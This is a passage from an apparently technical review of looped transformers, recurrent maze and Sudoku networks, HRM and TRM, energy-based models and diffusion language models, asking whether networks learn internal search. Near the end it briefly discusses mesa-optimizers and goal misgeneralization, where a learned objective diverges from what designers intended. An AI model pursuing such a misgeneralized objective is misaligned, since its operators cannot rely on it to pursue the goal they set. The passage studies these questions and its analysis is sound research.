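By this formula, 12 layers can follow about 55 rearrangements and 24 layers about 310. Each doubling of the number of rearrangements took 4.8 more layers, between the theoretical figures of four with separate weights and eight with a loop. Doubling the width of a six-layer model let it follow only about seven more rearrangements.

Looped models also learned demanding tasks in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*. A single layer run 12 times added 32 three-digit numbers with 99.6% accuracy, while a model with 12 separate layers scored 100% and one layer run once scored 0%. The looped layer also scored 99.9% on sums of 24 numbers, though it had trained only on sums of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. On the 32-hop problem, one layer run six times scored 99.5%. None of these tests used problems longer than those in training, so they do not show whether the models learned a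 procedure that works on longer ones.

Length-generalization experiments test this directly by training on short problems and testing on longer ones. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes a model designed for this purpose. Like Huginn, it can run its block for any chosen number of steps and receives the input again at every step. It has no positional encodings, which normally mark each token's position, so that the choice of encoding cannot affect the results.

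*What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) reports that looped attention outperformed a single attention pass on strings longer than those in training. The strings came from a small artificial language and had at most 17 symbols. The comparison does not separate the effect of reusing weights from that of extra depth.

The best evidence of a learned procedure is in *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026). Its small looped models learned to follow relations between entities in a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) on inputs of up to length 12. On inputs of length 15, the learned attention pattern continued step by step past the twelfth position, and the right information reached the answer position every time. On inputs of length 20, replacing an internal cue that helps select the next relation reduced accuracy at the fourteenth hop to 9.4%. These results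 suggest the models reused the same operation on hops they had never seen in training.

Other learned procedures break down on longer inputs. The Universal Transformer failed on almost all additions much longer than those in training, although weights that perform addition correctly exist. The knowledge-graph models handled a few more hops than they were trained on, just as small recurrent networks have solved mazes larger than those in training. However, following relations is another chained lookup, which needs no search.

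## Small recurrent networks trained on mazes, Sudoku and ARC

The strongest evidence that extra iterations let networks solve harder problems comes from small networks, each trained on a single kind of puzzle. Some have solved mazes with about 500 times the area of any they were trained on. Mazes, Sudoku and chess look like search problems, so a network that solves them by running longer might have learned to search.

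### Mazes and prefix sums

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained looped networks on easy problems and tested them on harder ones with more iterations. The core is a block of four convolutional layers, which update each point of an image or string from the points around it. There were three tasks:

- **Prefix sums.** The network reads a string of bits and outputs, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd. For 1, 0, 1, 1 the answer is 1, 1, 0, 1. Training strings had 32 bits.
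- **Mazes.** The network reads a picture of a maze and marks the path from start to finish. Training mazes measured 9 × 9 squares including walls, which leaves only 5 × 5 cells.
- **Chess puzzles.** The network marks the best move. It trained on puzzles with low difficulty ratings and faced higher-rated ones in the test.

Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes at that depth, and more than 70% with five extra iterations. On prefix sums, the network settled the bits in order from the start of the string, much as a simple program would.

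### Recall and the progressive loss

These networks performed worse when they ran for much longer than in training. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this "overthinking". Kaya and colleagues had used the word for fixed-depth networks that reach a correct answer in an earlier layer and then lose it in a later one. Bansal and colleagues prevented the problem with two changes.

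Recall gives the core a fresh copy of the problem $x$ at every iteration, as in Huginn:

$$\phi_n=r([\phi_{n-1},x]),$$

where $r$ is the core, $\phi_n$ is the state after iteration $n$, and the brackets join the state to the problem. Without recall, the state is the network's only record of the maze, and errors can build up in it over thousands of iterations.

The progressive loss trains the core to improve a half-finished answer. Training runs a random number of iterations without gradients, then a further random number with gradients, and scores the result. If the numbers are 12 and 9, the network must turn whatever state it has after 12 iterations into the solution 9 iterations later. This discourages it from learning behaviour tied to a particular iteration. The full loss is

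$$L=(1-\alpha)L_{30}+\alpha L_{\text{progressive}},$$

where $L_{30}$ scores an ordinary run of 30 iterations, the training maximum. The best weight $\alpha$ was 1 for prefix sums but only 0.01 for mazes.

| Network | 512-bit strings solved | 59 × 59 mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0% | almost none |
| Recall only | about 97%, in roughly 400 iterations | 83% |
| Recall and progressive loss | about 97%, in roughly 200 iterations | 97% |

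The best maze networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 × 201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. Bansal and colleagues show a network solving one 801 × 801 maze with 20,000 iterations. The gains were much smaller in chess, the task most likely to need search. The two changes raised chess accuracy by about 4%, and in long runs they mainly kept it from falling.

Recall also let the networks recover from interference. When Bansal and colleagues erased the state after 50 iterations, the network solved the maze again from scratch. When they replaced the state with one from a different maze, the network went back to solving the maze in its input. This complicates the third test for search, because later iterations could undo an experimenter's change to the state. The experimenter would have to repeat the change or make it near the end of the run.

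### Path independence

A network that recovers in this way ends up in the same place wherever it starts. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call this path independence and argue that it determines whether a network can use extra iterations. For example, the rule $x\to(x+1)/2$ is path independent because repeating it approaches 1 from any starting point. Starting from 9 it gives 5, 3, 2 and 1.5, and starting from −7 it gives −3, −1, 0 and 0.5. The rule $x\to x+1$ is not path independent, because its result depends on the starting point and the number of steps.

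To measure path independence, they run a network on two problems until each state settles. They then swap the two final states, use them as new starting points, and run the network again. The alignment score is the average cosine similarity between each problem's old and new final states, and a score of 1 means the starting point made no difference. They also searched for starting states that would mislead the network:

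| Network and task | Alignment score | Accuracy | Accuracy from a misleading start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, 13 × 13 mazes | 0.32 | 87% | 0% |
| Path-independent, 13 × 13 mazes | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Path-dependent, 64-bit prefix sums | 0.62 | 67% | 0% |
| Path-independent, 64-bit prefix sums | 0.99 | 100% | 100% |

This correlation could have had another cause, so Anil and colleagues retrained 12 prefix-sum networks in ways that encouraged or discouraged path independence. Starting half the examples from random noise, or varying the number of iterations, raised both alignment and accuracy on longer strings, while penalising alignment lowered both. The alignment score also tended to separate right from wrong answers on individual problems, so it can flag doubtful answers when the solution is unknown.

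### Mazes of a different kind

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested whether maze-solving networks still work when the mazes change in ways other than size. They used two trained networks, DT-Net from Bansal and colleagues and PI-Net from Anil and colleagues. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99 × 99, and PI-Net did nearly as well up to 59 × 59.

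In the original training mazes, the start was always at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed several openings at the start, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. More iterations did not help. The training mazes also never contained loops, and accuracy dropped steeply on test mazes that did. Iterations beyond the first 30 made no difference there either.

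DT-Net's failures suggest that it learned something close to dead-end filling, a simple way to solve a maze without loops. The method blocks every cell with only one open neighbour, except the start and finish, and repeats until only the path remains. A side passage three cells long disappears in three rounds, so larger mazes with longer passages need more rounds. Loops stay in place because they have no dead end. DT-Net's output matched dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including mazes where the method gives the wrong answer. However, DT-Net often fails when the start has several openings, while dead-end filling still works.

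DT-Net therefore passes the first test for open-ended search, but it probably runs something close to a fixed elimination procedure. Its training mazes had no loops, so there was only one route between any two points and the network never had to compare routes. Knutson and colleagues suggest that this may be a case of goal misgeneralization, as when a maze agent searches for red things instead of doors.

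Adding loops to a small fraction of the training mazes greatly improved accuracy on mazes with loops. But the retrained networks were worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and Knutson and colleagues could not match the networks' behaviour to any known algorithm.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In 2025 looped puzzle networks drew wide attention through the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, presented as a brain-inspired alternative to chain of thought. It has 27 million parameters and fills in the whole answer grid at once. Two four-layer transformers take turns. The low-level module updates its state $z_L$ several times while the high-level state $z_H$ stays fixed, and then the high-level module updates once:

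$$z_L\leftarrow f_L(z_L,z_H,x)\quad\text{repeated, then}\quad z_H\leftarrow f_H(z_H,z_L).$$

Wang and colleagues intend each high-level update to give the low-level module a new problem to work on, so that the loop does not settle too early. A segment has two cycles, each with two low-level updates and one high-level update, for a total of six module runs and 24 layers. The model runs up to 16 segments, or 384 layers.

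Deep supervision scores the network's answer and updates the weights after every segment, then passes the state to the next segment without gradients. It resembles the progressive loss because both train the network to improve on a state it has already produced.

Within a segment, gradients flow only through the last update of each module. The justification assumes that the state has reached a fixed point. The exact gradient then contains the factor

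$$(I-J)^{-1}=I+J+J^2+\dots,$$

where $J$ describes how a small change in the state affects the next state. HRM keeps only the first term, $I$, which saves memory. In one dimension, with $J=0.5$, the exact factor is 2 and the approximation is 1. With $J=0.9$ the exact factor is 10, so the approximation is poor when the state settles slowly. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, objects that HRM applies it after only four module runs, when the state is unlikely to have reached a fixed point.

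HRM's halting head estimates two values after each segment. The value of halting is the chance that the current answer is correct, and the value of continuing is the larger of the two values after the next segment. The model halts when halting has the higher value. Training uses no ponder cost, and it sometimes forces the model to run past that point so that it explores greater depths.

Wang and colleagues trained a separate HRM for each benchmark, using about 1,000 examples before augmentation. Sudoku-Extreme contains puzzles on which a good solver program must backtrack 22 times on average, and in Maze-Hard the model must find the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze. HRM solved 55% of the Sudoku puzzles and 75% of the mazes, while the language models they tested solved none. In each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one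 grid into the other. HRM scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7, both from early 2025.

On Sudoku, a model trained with at most eight segments improved when it ran 16 at test time. This is depth extrapolation, but the test puzzles came from the same distribution as the training puzzles, so it does not show that the model can solve harder problems than it trained on. Extra segments added little on ARC-AGI.

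### ARC Prize's audit

In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, investigated which parts of HRM produced its score. It first tested the model on puzzles that are not public. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, a summary of the audit. The ARC-AGI-1 score is lower than the published one but still impressive for such a small model.

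The two-module design mattered little. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau's account of the audit, replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer lowered HRM's score from 39.0% to 35.7%. The outer loop over segments mattered much more. Training with deep supervision raised accuracy from 19% to 39%. The audit therefore supports repeated refinement, especially during training, but not the hierarchy.

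The audit also found that most of the performance came from memorising solutions to the specific tasks used in the evaluation. HRM's training data include the worked examples from those tasks, though not the test answers, and each puzzle has its own learned identifier. At test time the model solves 1,000 altered versions of a puzzle, such as ones with rotated grids or swapped colours, and submits the two most common answers. This differs from giving a language model an unfamiliar puzzle in a prompt, so the comparison with o3-mini-high is weak evidence of which system reasons better.

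### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces the two modules with one network of two layers. It reinterprets HRM's high-level state as the current answer $y$ and the low-level state as working notes $z$. Each round updates the notes six times using the problem, the answer and the notes, then updates the answer once:

$$z\leftarrow f(x,y,z)\quad\text{six times, then}\quad y\leftarrow f(y,z).$$

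Each supervision step has three rounds. The first two run without gradients. Training backpropagates through the whole third round, so it does not need to assume a fixed point. A step contains 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers, and 16 steps contain 672.

Tests on Sudoku-Extreme show which choices mattered:

| Version | Accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% | 27M |
| TRM | 87.4% | 5M |
| TRM with two separate networks | 82.4% | 10M |
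| TRM with four layers and half as many note updates | 79.5% | 10M |
| TRM with fewer rounds and updates | 73.7% | 5M |
| TRM with HRM's one-step gradient | 56.5% | 5M |

Training TRM with a one-step gradient removed nearly all of its advantage over HRM. Adding parameters made the results worse, probably because a larger network overfits when trained on only 1,000 puzzles. TRM also scored higher than HRM on Maze-Hard (85% versus 75%), ARC-AGI-1 (45% versus 40%) and ARC-AGI-2 (8% versus 5%). It won the top paper award in the 2025 ARC Prize competition, in which the highest-scoring entry reached 24.0% on a private ARC-AGI-2 set.

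TRM's ARC results depend less on long recursion than one would expect from its design. The checkpoint released for ARC-AGI-1 reached most of its final accuracy after the first recursion step. Voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added 10.75 percentage points over a single run. Replacing a puzzle's identifier with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero.

Darlow, Regan and colleagues at Sakana AI introduced Continuous Thought Machines in 2025. These models also run an internal loop, but each neuron has its own small network that processes its recent activity. The model bases its answer on how the activity of pairs of neurons synchronizes over time. Its training loss averages the losses at two internal steps, the one with the lowest loss and the one where the model is most certain. This lets the model settle early on easy inputs without a ponder cost, and an operator can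 stop the loop once certainty is high enough.

### Reasoning or guessing

Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's intermediate states into draft answers, an analysis they call preliminary. On mazes, the drafts appeared to follow several paths at once and then drop the blocked ones. On Sudoku, they looked like a depth-first search that backtracks from dead ends. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that such readouts show what a state represents but not how the network produces the answer. A network that repeatedly corrects conflicting digits would also revise its answer from one draft to the next.

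*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that HRM has several fixed points for the same puzzle, some of which are wrong solutions. The model usually stays at the first one it reaches, which tends to be closest to its starting state. The paper calls this guessing. To search, a network would need a way to reject a wrong solution and continue. The paper develops a rough method for telling true fixed points from false ones and reports large gains from an augmented version of HRM. But if a program runs a network from several starts and picks the best result, part of the search takes place outside the network.

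By this account, HRM is not path independent, because its answer depends on where it starts. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) combines the two lines of work. It argues that models reason better with more computation when they learn attractors, which are states the loop moves towards from a range of starting points. An attractor helps only if it is a correct solution, and path independence alone does not ensure this, because a network could reach the same wrong answer from every starting point.

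*DART* (2026) instead attributes poor extrapolation to the imbalance between valid and invalid solutions. A maze may have one correct marking and an enormous number of wrong ones, and easy training problems show the network few of the errors it could make on harder problems. To address this, the paper uses a form of adversarial training and leaves the recurrent architecture unchanged.

### Halting at test time

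Learned halting plays almost no part in these results. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran a set number of iterations and kept the output with the highest confidence. Bansal and colleagues used no stopping rule, since running too long did no harm. Wang and colleagues report that halting saved HRM many segments on Sudoku with little loss of accuracy, but Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that HRM runs all 16 segments at test time for its best scores. The halting head mainly helps in training, where HRM spends fewer than two segments on the average Sudoku-Extreme puzzle. TRM keeps a simpler head that only predicts whether the current answer is correct, which removes the second forward pass that HRM's head needs in training. TRM reached 87.4% accuracy with this head and 86.1% with HRM's method.

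Training networks to finish early can also harm extrapolation. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues penalized running time by weighting the loss more heavily at later iterations. The resulting networks solved 93.8% of 33 × 33 mazes but none of the 59 × 59 mazes.

A rule that halts the network only when its state stops changing would usually fail to halt DT-Net. Knutson and colleagues found that DT-Net usually ends by alternating between two states, even when its answer is correct and no longer changes.

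### Narrow training tasks

Each of these networks learned one type of puzzle in a fixed format, and the maze results show that performance can depend heavily on details of the training set. The tests of HRM and TRM cover an even narrower range of sizes, because every Sudoku grid is 9 × 9 and the Maze-Hard test mazes are as large as the training mazes. Their scores show that a small network can learn a difficult task from few examples, but not that it can solve harder instances than those it trained on, as DT-Net does.

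Huang and colleagues tested whether HRM's two-state design carries over to language models. They split the state of a looped model with 730 million parameters into high-level and low-level states, keeping the computation and training data the same. Both states shared one core, as in TRM. Scores rose by more than a point on three of ten benchmarks and fell by more than a point on three others. The largest change was a drop in accuracy from 29.2% to 22.0% on competition maths.

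## Energy-based models that answer by minimising a learned score

HRM and TRM estimate whether an answer is correct, but they use the estimate only to decide when to stop. An energy-based model uses a score to improve the answer itself. Its network takes an input $x$ and a candidate answer $y$ and outputs a single number, the energy $E(x,y)$, which should be low when the answer fits the input. To solve a problem, a program starts from a random $y$ and repeatedly changes it to lower the energy:

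$$y\leftarrow y-\alpha\nabla_y E(x,y).$$

The gradient $\nabla_y E$ points in the direction in which the energy rises fastest, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The program repeats the update until the gradient is close to zero, so it can run for more iterations on some inputs than on others without a halting head.

### Local minima, restarts and noise

Real answers are long vectors, but a single number is enough to show how descent can fail. Take

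$$E(y)=(y^2-1)^2+0.3y,\qquad \frac{dE}{dy}=4y^3-4y+0.3.$$

This energy has two valleys, with their lowest points near $y=0.96$ and $y=-1.04$, and a hilltop between them near 0.08. Descent from $y=0.5$ with a step size of 0.1 goes as follows:

| Iteration | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | −1.20 | −1.23 | −1.03 | −0.66 | −0.31 | −0.11 |
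| Energy | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The answer settles near 0.96, a local minimum where the energy is 0.29. The energy falls to −0.31 in the other valley, but descent never reaches that valley, even with more iterations, because the gradient gives only the slope at the current point.

One remedy is to run the descent from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest energy. If the starting points are drawn evenly between −1 and 1, 54% lead to the lower valley, so five attempts find it at least once 98% of the time. Another remedy, Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to every step. The energy then has to rise by 0.72 for the answer to leave the higher valley and by 1.32 for it to leave the lower one, so the answer tends to end up in the lower one. Both remedies assume that the energy ranks the answers correctly, and they would make the result worse if the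 right answer were the one near 0.96.

### Training through the descent

The most direct way to train the network is to run a few steps of descent, compare the final $y$ with the correct answer, and adjust the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error. Each step already contains a derivative of the energy, so finding out how the weights affect the result requires a derivative of a derivative. For a single number $y$ and a single weight $\theta$,

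$$\frac{dy_{t+1}}{d\theta}=\left(1-\alpha\frac{\partial^2E}{\partial y^2}\right)\frac{dy_t}{d\theta}-\alpha\frac{\partial^2E}{\partial\theta\,\partial y}.$$

Suppose the 0.3 in the example is a learned weight $\theta$. Starting from $y=0.5$, a small increase in $\theta$ moves the result left by 0.1 times the increase after one step and 0.194 times the increase after two. If the correct answer is −1, training will therefore raise $\theta$. Once $\theta$ passes 1.54, the right-hand valley disappears and descent leads to the left-hand one from starting points on either side. Training can thus remove a local minimum, so that the program doesn't have to learn to escape it.

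### Graph and matrix problems

In *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, Du, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a model called IREM this way, with five steps of descent. Backpropagating through only the last step cut memory use to about a third without raising the error. They also stored earlier results and started some descents from them, which prepared the model for longer runs. On the shortest-path task, this reduced the error from 0.049 to 0.029.

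The test problems were harder than those in training. The graphs had 15 points instead of at most 10, for example, and the numbers to add were larger. The table gives the mean squared error, compared with the best of four other networks:

| Task | IREM | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a graph's links | 0.002 | 0.311 |
| Adding vectors | 0.002 | 0.158 |
| Shortest paths | 0.046 | 0.108 |
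| Finding connected parts of a graph | 0.217 | 0.277 |
| Filling in a matrix | 0.207 | 0.210 |
| Inverting a matrix | 0.208 | 0.212 |

IREM's lead is large on the first three tasks and close to zero on the last two. The alternatives were also weak, since none could copy its input. The longer runs are more relevant to open-ended search. IREM's shortest-path error kept falling when it ran for more than five steps on graphs of up to 30 points, while a recurrent network did not benefit. IREM gained little on parity, the task on which PonderNet had extrapolated.

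Du and colleagues argue that an energy is easier to learn than a direct solution because checking an answer is easier than finding one. Their example is 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for many variables so that every clause in a list holds. An energy that counts the broken clauses is quick to compute, whereas finding an assignment that breaks none is believed to take exponential time in the worst case. They acknowledge, however, that minimising the energy would in principle take about as much computation as solving the problem directly.

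### From smooth landscapes to sharp ones

*Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (Du, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2024) tackled both the amount of computation needed for training and the local minima. Its model, IRED, learns ten energies for each problem, from very smooth to sharp, and descends them in turn, starting each descent from the previous result. The toy energy shows why this can help. Averaging it over random shifts with a standard deviation of 0.6 leaves one valley, with its lowest point near −0.36, and descent on the original energy from there leads to −1.04. IRED blurs the distribution of answers rather than the energy itself, but for the same purpose.

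Training does not backpropagate through the descent. It adds noise $\epsilon$ to the correct answer $y^*$ and teaches the gradient to match that noise:

$$L=\big\|\nabla_y E_\theta(x,\tilde y,k)-\epsilon\big\|^2,\qquad \tilde y=\sqrt{1-\sigma_k^2}\,y^*+\sigma_k\epsilon,$$

where $k$ is the landscape and $\sigma_k$ its noise level. A step against the gradient then removes some of the noise. This loss still needs a second-order gradient, but only for one step. A second loss compares the energy of the correct answer, $E^+$, with that of a corrupted one, $E^-$:

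$$L_{\text{contrast}}=-\log\frac{e^{-E^+}}{e^{-E^+}+e^{-E^-}}.$$

The loss is 0.13 when the correct answer has energy 1 and the corrupted one has energy 3, and 2.13 when the energies are swapped. On matrix problems, training makes the corrupted answers by adding noise to correct ones and then running two steps of descent.

IRED trained on Sudoku puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in. The harder test puzzles had only 17 to 34:

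| Method | Puzzles like those in training | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| IRED | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Recurrent relational network | 99.8% | 28.6% |
| IREM | 93.5% | 24.6% |
| Diffusion model | 66.1% | 10.3% |
| SAT-Net, a solver for logical constraints | 98.3% | 3.2% |

Taking more steps on each landscape raised accuracy substantially on the harder puzzles but only modestly on the easier ones. Because the operator sets the number of steps, this result fits the pattern required by the first test for open-ended search. It is better evidence than HRM's Sudoku scores, because HRM's test puzzles were no harder than its training puzzles. But the effect varies by task. On matrix inversion, going from 10 to 40 steps reduced the error on harder problems by only 2%, from 0.2110 to 0.2063.

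Some of IRED's failures come from its learned energy function rather than from the search getting stuck. Du and colleagues found that the model gave some invalid Sudoku grids lower energy than the correct solution. On these puzzles, a search that was better at minimising energy would be more likely to return a wrong answer.

### Energy-Based Transformers

IREM and IRED used small networks trained on one task at a time. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language, video and images. In its language models (EBTs), the candidate $y$ is a set of probabilities for the next token. The candidate starts out random, and the transformer scores how well it fits the preceding text. The model runs a separate descent for each token.

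Training used two or three steps of descent, because longer descents made it unstable. Even two steps take about 6.7 times as much compute as training an ordinary transformer with the same number of weights, $N$, which needs about $6N$ operations per token. Each step of descent takes about $10N$, including the second-order gradient, and the model must process each position twice, once as known text and once as a candidate, for a total of $20N$ per step.

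Gladstone and colleagues report that energy-based transformers (EBTs) have an "up to 35% higher scaling rate" than ordinary transformers. Their loss falls faster as training is scaled up, but it need not be lower. The advantage was clear for data, batch size and depth but slight for parameters and total compute. The models had 6 million to 708 million parameters outside the embeddings. When two trained language models were compared directly, the EBT had the worse perplexity on its training distribution, 33.4 against 31.4, though it did better on three of four other datasets. The prediction that EBTs will overtake ordinary transformers therefore relies on extending the trend to training runs about a thousand times larger.

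Gladstone and colleagues tested extra computation at inference on very small models, with about 6 million parameters according to the text and 49 million according to a table of settings. Taking more steps and choosing the lowest-energy candidate improved perplexity by up to 29% on unfamiliar text. They contrast this with the ordinary transformer, which cannot improve because it runs only once per token. A fairer comparison would give the same inference compute to a larger ordinary model.

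Tests on a bracket-matching task separate the two kinds of extra computation. The figures are improvements in perplexity:

| Training method | More steps | More steps and lowest-energy choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.2% | 18.7% |
| Without noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| Without random step sizes | −1.5% | 0.2% |

Noise in training made a single descent less effective but made it worthwhile to run several and choose among the results, presumably because the candidates differed more. Early in training, choosing among ten candidates sometimes gave a worse result than choosing among two. Gladstone and colleagues think the larger set was more likely to include a bad prediction with a misleadingly low energy, the same fault that IRED had on Sudoku. With more training, this problem became less common, and on bracket matching the gain from choosing among five candidates grew from 4–8% to 10–14%.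 They did not see this growth on the other benchmarks.

Energies fell quickly for predictable words such as "the" and stayed high for words such as "fox". Halting once the energy settles would therefore use the most steps on unpredictable tokens, as Wu and colleagues' halting heads did, whether or not the extra steps helped.

EBTs removed noise from images better than a diffusion transformer, using 3 forward passes where the transformer used 300. They failed at generating images from captions, a task where many different images are correct, and often produced blurred ones. Gladstone and colleagues attribute the blur to training that makes the energy convex around each correct answer, so that neighbouring minima merge into one at their average. This seriously limits search, because a single minimum is easy to reach by descent but leaves no alternatives to compare.

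### Later models

Two follow-ups from 2026 extend the method to images and puzzles but do not test the language results at larger scale. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) trains with 40 steps and generates with 60, far more than worked for EBTs, and reports using similar or less compute than diffusion transformers of the same size.

Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, return to the puzzles used for HRM and TRM. Three of the paper's five authors also worked on EBTs, so it is not an independent check. Their model applies the energy to a hidden state, from which it decodes the answer, and stops when the gradient is small. To deal with wrong answers that look finished, training also measures how much the state is still changing, $r$, and turns it into a score

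$$p=\sigma\left(\frac{\delta-r}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $\delta$ a threshold and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the score changes. Training pushes $p$ towards 1 when the answer is correct and towards 0 when it is wrong, so the model learns to settle only on correct answers. It also runs several descents on each puzzle and trains only the one closest to a valid solution, which lets different valleys come to represent different solutions.

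Chen and colleagues report that their model reached 99.9% accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, where TRM scored 87.4%, and used 345 times less inference compute than the next-best model. They also report that it finds a wide range of valid solutions to puzzles that have several, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. If these results hold up, the objection that energy training merges alternative solutions does not apply, at least for small puzzles.

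### Deep equilibrium models

A deep equilibrium model also computes until it settles, but it has no energy. It applies one block $f$ to a state $z$ and defines its output as the fixed point

$$z^*=f_\theta(z^*,x).$$

The simplest way to find $z^*$ is to apply the block repeatedly until the change falls below a tolerance. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) notes that faster methods, such as Anderson's, are usual in practice. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) points out that the number of iterations depends on how strongly the block pulls states together and how hard the input is.

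Training does not have to store the iterations. At the fixed point, the gradient of the loss $\ell$ is

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z^*}\,(I-J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta},$$

where the inverse is the factor that HRM approximates by $I$. Rather than computing the inverse, a program can solve a second, linear fixed-point problem, as *TorchDEQ* (2023) explains. Memory use therefore stays the same however many iterations the solver runs. According to *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021), such models have scaled to language modelling and image classification.

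Without an energy, a model cannot rank the fixed points it reaches from different restarts, so it has no way to choose among them. Repeatedly applying a block can also lead to an endless cycle, as when DT-Net alternates between two states. Energy descent with small enough steps avoids such cycles because every step lowers the energy.

### A built-in optimizer with a learned objective

It is an open question whether a looped transformer is a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that runs an optimization process of its own, because training produces the whole update and nobody knows in advance what it computes. In an energy-based model, the programmer writes the descent procedure and training supplies only the energy function. The complete system is therefore an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it is not evidence that networks learn to search by themselves, since the search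 was programmed.

Their concern about objectives still applies. The learned energy acts as the mesa-objective and can differ from what the designers wanted, as when IRED's energy favoured an invalid Sudoku grid. The mismatch is unusually easy to detect here because an experimenter can compute and compare the energies of any two answers. The objective is also easy to change. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe adding energies to combine requirements, such as a robot's destination and the obstacles it must avoid. In the toy example, adding $-0.6y$ makes the right-hand valley the lower one. The third test, which checks whether raising a candidate's score changes the answer, is then less informative because the programmer built in that dependence.

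The descent may also do very little of the work. Suppose the network's layers compute an answer $a(x)$ and return the energy

$$E(x,y)=\tfrac12\,\|y-a(x)\|^2.$$

The gradient is $y-a(x)$, so one descent step of size 1 reaches $a(x)$. The network's layers have already solved the problem, and the descent only outputs the result. Training through two or three descent steps does not prevent this. IRED gains from extra steps on harder puzzles, which suggests that its descent does more than output an answer the layers have already computed.

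Each descent refines only one candidate, even when it is useful. Running several descents and keeping the lowest-energy result meets the definition of search, because it generates, evaluates and selects candidates. In IREM, IRED and EBTs, however, ordinary code restarts the descent and selects the result, and each attempt uses no information from the others. An operator can add any number of attempts, but they help only while the model assigns lower energy to good answers than to bad ones.

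Learned updates and built-in energy descent can also overlap. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) shows that attention and feed-forward layers can be rewritten as steps that lower an energy when certain weights are shared. A looped transformer might therefore be lowering an energy that nobody specified, and an experimenter would have to recover that energy from the weights before using it to compare answers.

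## Diffusion language models and whether denoising plans ahead

Like energy descent, diffusion language models work on a whole answer at once. They start from a row of blanks and fill them in over a series of passes called denoising steps. Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion model can fill in the end of an answer before the beginning, so several researchers say that it plans ahead.

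"Planning" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean filling in an answer in a good order, like a Sudoku player who always fills a cell that has only one possible digit and never compares solutions. It can also mean comparing alternative plans and choosing the best, and only the second is internal search.

### Masking and the training loss

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model. One step of its training works as follows:

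1. Take a text $x_0$ of $L$ tokens and draw a masking ratio $t$ evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token with a blank, independently, with probability $t$. The result is $x_t$.
3. Predict all the blanks at once with a transformer that can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.
4. Score the predictions at the blanks only.

The loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\left[\frac1t\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{blanks}}\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)\right].$$

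Suppose the text is "fish and chips please", the ratio $t$ is 0.5, and the first and third words become blanks. If the model gives "fish" and "chips" a probability of 0.6 each, the loss is 2 × (0.51 + 0.51) = 2.04. Dividing by $t$ compensates for there being fewer blanks at low ratios. Because the ratio can be close to 1, the model is also trained on texts that are almost entirely blank, as they are when generation begins.

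### Filling in four blanks

To generate text, the user chooses a length and a number of steps. At each step, as the masking ratio falls from $t$ to $s$, the model predicts all the blanks and then turns a fraction $s/t$ of the new predictions back into blanks. In theory it should choose these at random, but LLaDA usually keeps the predictions with the highest probability, a rule called low-confidence remasking.

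Imagine a model trained on orders at a café, where 60% of customers say "fish and chips please" and 40% say "ham and eggs please". With two steps, half of the four predictions go back to blanks after the first:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
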